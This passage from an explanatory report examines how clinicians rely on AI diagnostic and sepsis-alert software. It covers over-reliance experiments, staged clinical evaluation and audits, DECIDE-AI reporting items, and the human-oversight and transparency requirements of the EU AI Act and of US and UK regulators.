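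The weakness of this account is that marking a finding seems to help clinicians accept correct advice more than it helps them reject wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong findings. The researchers left the experiment out of their main analysis because the explanations were designed by hand, but it is still good evidence of how radiologists respond to such explanations. A mark that leads a radiologist to a fold of skin, as in the earlier example, may convince her that she has found a collapsed lung. Researchers could test this by using the same annotations on scans where the model's mistakes are easy to recognise and on scans where they aren't.

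Clinicians can also fail to notice an AI's mistakes when they see evidence of them. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 invented patients and saw straight away whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100. The physicians gave the drug an average rating of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

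The labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about 3 of the 30 untreated, so they saw little evidence of how many would have recovered without treatment. They treated 56% of the others, which gave them a much better comparison, and their rating for that group was almost exactly right. The experiment did not test explanations, but an explanation of why the AI chose a label would not have supplied the missing comparison.

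## Testing in the clinic and what regulators ask

The physicians who misjudged the drug in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* learned straight away whether each patient recovered. Doctors at work may wait days to find out, or never find out. They also use the same software for months, with other patients waiting. An explanation that helps in a one-hour experiment may have no effect on a busy ward, or may stop helping once doctors are used to it.

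Developers can find this out in stages, much as drug companies give a new medicine to a few people before starting a large trial.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show about clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Clinicians try the display on stored or invented patients | Whether they understand it and catch planted mistakes |
| Silent running | The software runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its output | How many alerts they would get, and whether these would come in time |
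| Small live evaluation | A few clinicians use it for patients in their care | How it fits into their work, what goes wrong and how long they take to learn it |
| Controlled trial | Researchers randomly assign clinicians or wards to different versions | Whether it improves decisions and patients' health |
| Monitoring | The hospital checks samples of decisions in routine use | Whether reliance stays appropriate |

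Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) describe a similar sequence in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* and note that the field has no agreed names for the stages. Readers therefore have to identify a study's stage by what the researchers did rather than by what they called it.

### Simulation and silent running

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) describes a "field study" at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. Sixteen doctors, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and other staff tried a static mock-up of a display for predicting whether a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. It showed risk levels and LIME explanations for three sample patients, but the model wasn't running, and the risk levels were illustrations rather than predictions for those patients.

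Simulated sessions like this one are good at finding faults in a display. For example, the charts numbered patients' visits instead of dating them, which Wu and colleagues think may have lowered the ratings for explainability. The staff also said that social circumstances were central to how they judged a patient's risk, which is useful to know before building the final version. The study couldn't show whether the staff would rely on good predictions and reject bad ones, because they had no real predictions to judge.

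In silent running, the software makes predictions for real patients, but clinicians don't see them. Suppose an emergency department silently runs the sepsis alert from the earlier example for four weeks and it generates 600 alerts, or about seven per shift with three shifts a day. In 360 cases the doctor had already started antibiotics, so only 240 alerts could have changed the treatment. The developers might then suppress alerts for patients already on antibiotics, before doctors start using the software and tire of the unnecessary alerts.

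Evaluators can also check the explanations during silent running. If a fast heartbeat comes first on the explanation chart in 500 of the 600 alerts, doctors will soon stop reading the chart, however faithful it is to the model. Silent running also records what doctors do without the software, which gives a baseline for later stages, but it can't show how they would respond to an alert.

### Small live evaluations and DECIDE-AI

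DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues, lists what researchers should report when an AI system is first used in live care. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped to write it, and each item needed the support of at least 80% of the final voting group. The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most studies. Much of the list concerns the people using the system.

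| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited clinicians, how experienced the clinicians were, what training they got and how often they used the system as intended |
| Workflow | What the output looked like, when it appeared, who made the final decision and how the work changed |
| Agreement | How often clinicians agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds |
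| Usability | The results of a recognised usability test, and how performance changed as clinicians gained experience |
| Errors | How often the system, its equipment or its users went wrong, why, whether anyone could correct the error and how it might affect patients |
| Modifications | Any change to the system during the study, with the date, the reason and the effect |

DECIDE-AI treats clinicians as study participants alongside patients, because a system's benefit depends on who uses it. It makes a comparison group optional, since a small study usually can't measure effectiveness. Researchers may improve the system during the study, which would be hard to justify in a large trial. They don't have to carry out every assessment it lists. For example, if they didn't study how clinicians' performance changed with experience, they can say so and give the reason.

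The list includes neither interpretability nor trust. Some of the experts doubted that interpretability affects a system's clinical value, and the group knew of no accepted way to measure interpretability or trust. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines written by consensus tend to be cautious, and they expect that later versions could change. Leaving both out was reasonable in 2022, but the case for omitting trust is weaker now that researchers have tested Hoffman's trust scale on a large sample.

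The item on agreement comes closest to measuring reliance, but researchers can satisfy it without reporting whether the advice was right. A team evaluating an explained system should report that too, along with clinicians' stated reasons for overriding the advice. For example, several clinicians might write "the chart only shows heart rate", an objection that an agreement rate of 70% would not reveal.

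Some researchers use the checklist to judge published work. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scores studies on how fully they report its items, which suits the checklist's purpose. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* uses it to assess the quality of six studies. Vasey and colleagues warn against using it to assess quality, because a badly designed study can still report every item.

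### Controlled trials in live care

Two further guidelines apply to large trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI covers its results, including how people and the AI interacted, what skills users needed and which cases went wrong.

Few studies have tested AI advice of any kind in live care, and the Copenhagen and Kenyan trials did not isolate the effect of an explanation. The emergency department study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues included explanations but found no change in doctors' diagnoses. There is therefore very little evidence on whether explanations help in practice.

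A live trial of the sepsis chart would give every doctor the same alerts and show the chart to only half of them. Doctors remember what they learn from a chart, so researchers should randomise doctors rather than patients. If doctors on the same ward discuss the charts, researchers should randomise whole wards.

This makes the trial larger, because decisions by the same doctor resemble one another. Researchers allow for it with the design effect:

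design effect = 1 + (alerts per doctor − 1) × share of variation due to differences between doctors

Suppose 40 doctors each respond to 50 alerts, and differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in their decisions. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 2,000 decisions carry as much information as about 580 independent ones. Running the trial for twice as long would raise this to only about 670, while recruiting twice as many doctors would raise it to about 1,160.

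### What changes over months

Clinicians adjust their trust as they see how a system performs. Vasey and colleagues point out that researchers need to know how this happens to plan training and decide when a trial should start collecting data. A trial that counts only the first two weeks may measure clinicians' unfamiliarity with the system, while one that starts after six months will miss early mistakes, which can also harm patients. It is better to record reliance from the first day and report the early period separately.

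In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 Australian intensive care clinicians discussed software that predicts when a patient will get worse. The paper concludes that explanations matter most for establishing trust and become less important as clinicians get to know a tool. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, because none of the clinicians was describing years of using an AI system. Eleven had used decision support without AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tool of this kind.

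The clinicians also saw cases in which two methods explained the same alert differently. This didn't worry them much as long as the alert was accurate, and every alert they saw was. On a ward, they would not know whether an alert was accurate, and an explanation is supposed to help them judge that.

**Alert fatigue.** Clinicians who get too many unhelpful alerts may stop paying attention to any of them. A falling acceptance rate doesn't prove this, because clinicians may have become better at rejecting bad alerts. For example, clinicians might at first accept 90% of correct alerts and 40% of wrong ones. If the figures six months later are 90% and 20%, they have become more selective. If the figures are 70% and 20%, they are probably ignoring more alerts overall.

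Doctors who always have AI software to help them recognise sepsis may become worse at recognising it without the software. A hospital can test this by asking doctors to judge stored cases without AI before the software arrives and every six months afterwards. If wards get the software at different times, the hospital can also compare doctors who have it with those who don't yet. Explanations could improve or weaken doctors' skill. A good chart might teach a trainee which signs matter, or it might make her less likely to look for them herself.

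For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. 75% said they would trust AI advice about a hypothetical stable patient, and 44% said they would trust it about a critically ill one. Darla and colleagues propose testing a gradual introduction of AI that starts with less seriously ill patients, where clinicians' trust is highest.

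That order makes sense if mistakes do less harm there, but high trust is a poor reason for it. Clinicians are likely to check advice less when they trust it more, and they see stable patients less often, so a wrong prediction could go unnoticed for longer.

Eleven of the clinicians also compared mock alerts in interviews, and ten preferred an opt-in version. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so the clinicians may have been responding to the wording. A few weeks of live use with each version would show which one clinicians respond to appropriately. The result could differ between an emergency department and an intensive care unit in the same hospital.

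### Monitoring 1,000 alerts

Once the sepsis alert is in routine use, the hospital's computers record how often doctors override it. Suppose doctors accept 700 of 1,000 alerts and override the other 300. An audit of patients' records finds that 10% of the accepted alerts were wrong and 40% of the overridden ones were right.

| | Alert right | Alert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 | 70 | 700 |
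| Overridden | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The audit found 70 cases of over-reliance and 120 of under-reliance, which can't be worked out from the 30% override rate alone. At another hospital with the same override rate and number of alerts, 20% of accepted alerts might be wrong and 5% of overridden ones right, which would mean 140 cases of over-reliance and 15 of under-reliance. The first hospital needs to find out why doctors reject good alerts, while the second needs to find out why they accept bad ones. A more persuasive chart would probably lead doctors at the second hospital to accept even more bad alerts.

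Doctors might have treated some of the 70 patients without any alert, so 70 is an upper limit on how often the software misled them. Some of the 120 doctors may have dismissed a correct alert because they had already started treatment, which isn't a mistake. A one-click "already treating" option for overriding an alert would identify these cases.

Auditing 1,000 records takes a lot of time, so the hospital might check 100 accepted and 100 overridden alerts instead. If it finds 10 wrong alerts in the first sample and 40 right ones in the second, its best estimates are still 70 cases of over-reliance and 120 of under-reliance. But the 95% confidence intervals, about 39 to 122 and 93 to 149, overlap, so the hospital couldn't be sure which problem was larger.

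The auditors should not know whether the doctor accepted the alert, because that could influence their judgement. Even then, the records may mislead them, because a doctor who accepts an alert orders blood tests, which may confirm sepsis, while a doctor who overrides it may order none. Some of the 180 overridden alerts that look wrong may therefore have been right. The auditors also need a sample of patients who triggered no alert, to count missed sepsis.

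This kind of audit measures how doctors use the alert and chart together. To test whether the chart still helps, the hospital could randomly choose a fifth of its doctors to see alerts without it and audit both groups. If neither under-reliance nor over-reliance differs between the groups after a year, the chart is no longer helping.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. A hospital should therefore decide before the first audit who can change the alert threshold or switch the software off, and after what audit results they should do so.

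### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which covers most software sold to help doctors diagnose or treat patients. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the developer) must make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and describe any features that help explain its output. The Act therefore doesn't require every system to explain its output with a heat map or a list of factors.

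The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives medical devices as an example of these products.

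Two other provisions may limit what hospitals gain from these articles:

- A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law, such as the medical device rules, already gives equivalent protection. It can then limit parts of the AI Act for those products, including Articles 13 and 14, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

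Providers and hospitals must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but the European Union states in the Omnibus that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

It is unclear what would count as proof that a system meets Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. For the sepsis alert, an assessor with a checklist might check whether the manual mentions automation bias, while researchers running an experiment would plant wrong alerts and count how many doctors accept them.

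*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The survey by Darla and colleagues supports this criticism. In it, 79% of the clinicians agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, so a warning would tell most of them something they already know. An experiment is the better test, because a tired doctor can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong alert.

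### The United States and the United Kingdom

US law gives some developers a reason to provide explanations. Since 2016, certain decision support software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map would not exempt the pneumothorax software.

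The sepsis alert is a doubtful candidate too, even though it can work from blood tests and show its reasons. In guidance from 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasoned that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, but guidance can't change the test in the statute. A SHAP chart is also probably not enough for a review, because it shows a doctor that lactate raised the score but not whether the model was right to give it so much weight.

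Software that counts as a medical device may need human-factors testing, which checks whether people can use it safely. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends this testing when a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm. Developers watch typical users carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each user group.

A test with 15 people is large enough to reveal a confusing screen but too small to measure over-reliance. If 15 doctors each saw one wrong sepsis alert and all of them rejected it, the share of doctors who would accept such an alert could still be as high as 18% (one-sided 95% confidence limit).

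In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published human-factors guidance for medical devices in 2021. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to try out methods for regulating AI medical devices, including ways to deal with explainability. What developers learn there becomes a legal requirement only if the MHRA or Parliament makes it one.

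### What developers must show about users

Most of these rules concern what developers tell or give to clinicians. Fewer require evidence of what clinicians then do.

| Rule or guidance | What developers disclose or provide | What they have to show about users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Accuracy, limitations and information for interpreting the output | No specific user test |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that staff can oversee and override | That it enables staff to understand the output and stay aware of automation bias, with no set test or pass mark |
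| US exemption for decision support | The basis for each recommendation, in a form clinicians can review | No test of whether clinicians review it |
| US and UK human-factors guidance | A usable design, with instructions and any necessary training | That typical users can carry out critical tasks safely |

None of these provisions requires a developer to show that clinicians decide better with an explanation than without one. A hospital can ask for that evidence before buying the software. For the sepsis alert, it should ask how often doctors accepted right and wrong alerts, with and without the chart, and how many doctors and patients the figures come from. If the developer has only satisfaction ratings, the hospital could make the purchase conditional on a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the alerts, followed by a small live evaluation on one ward.
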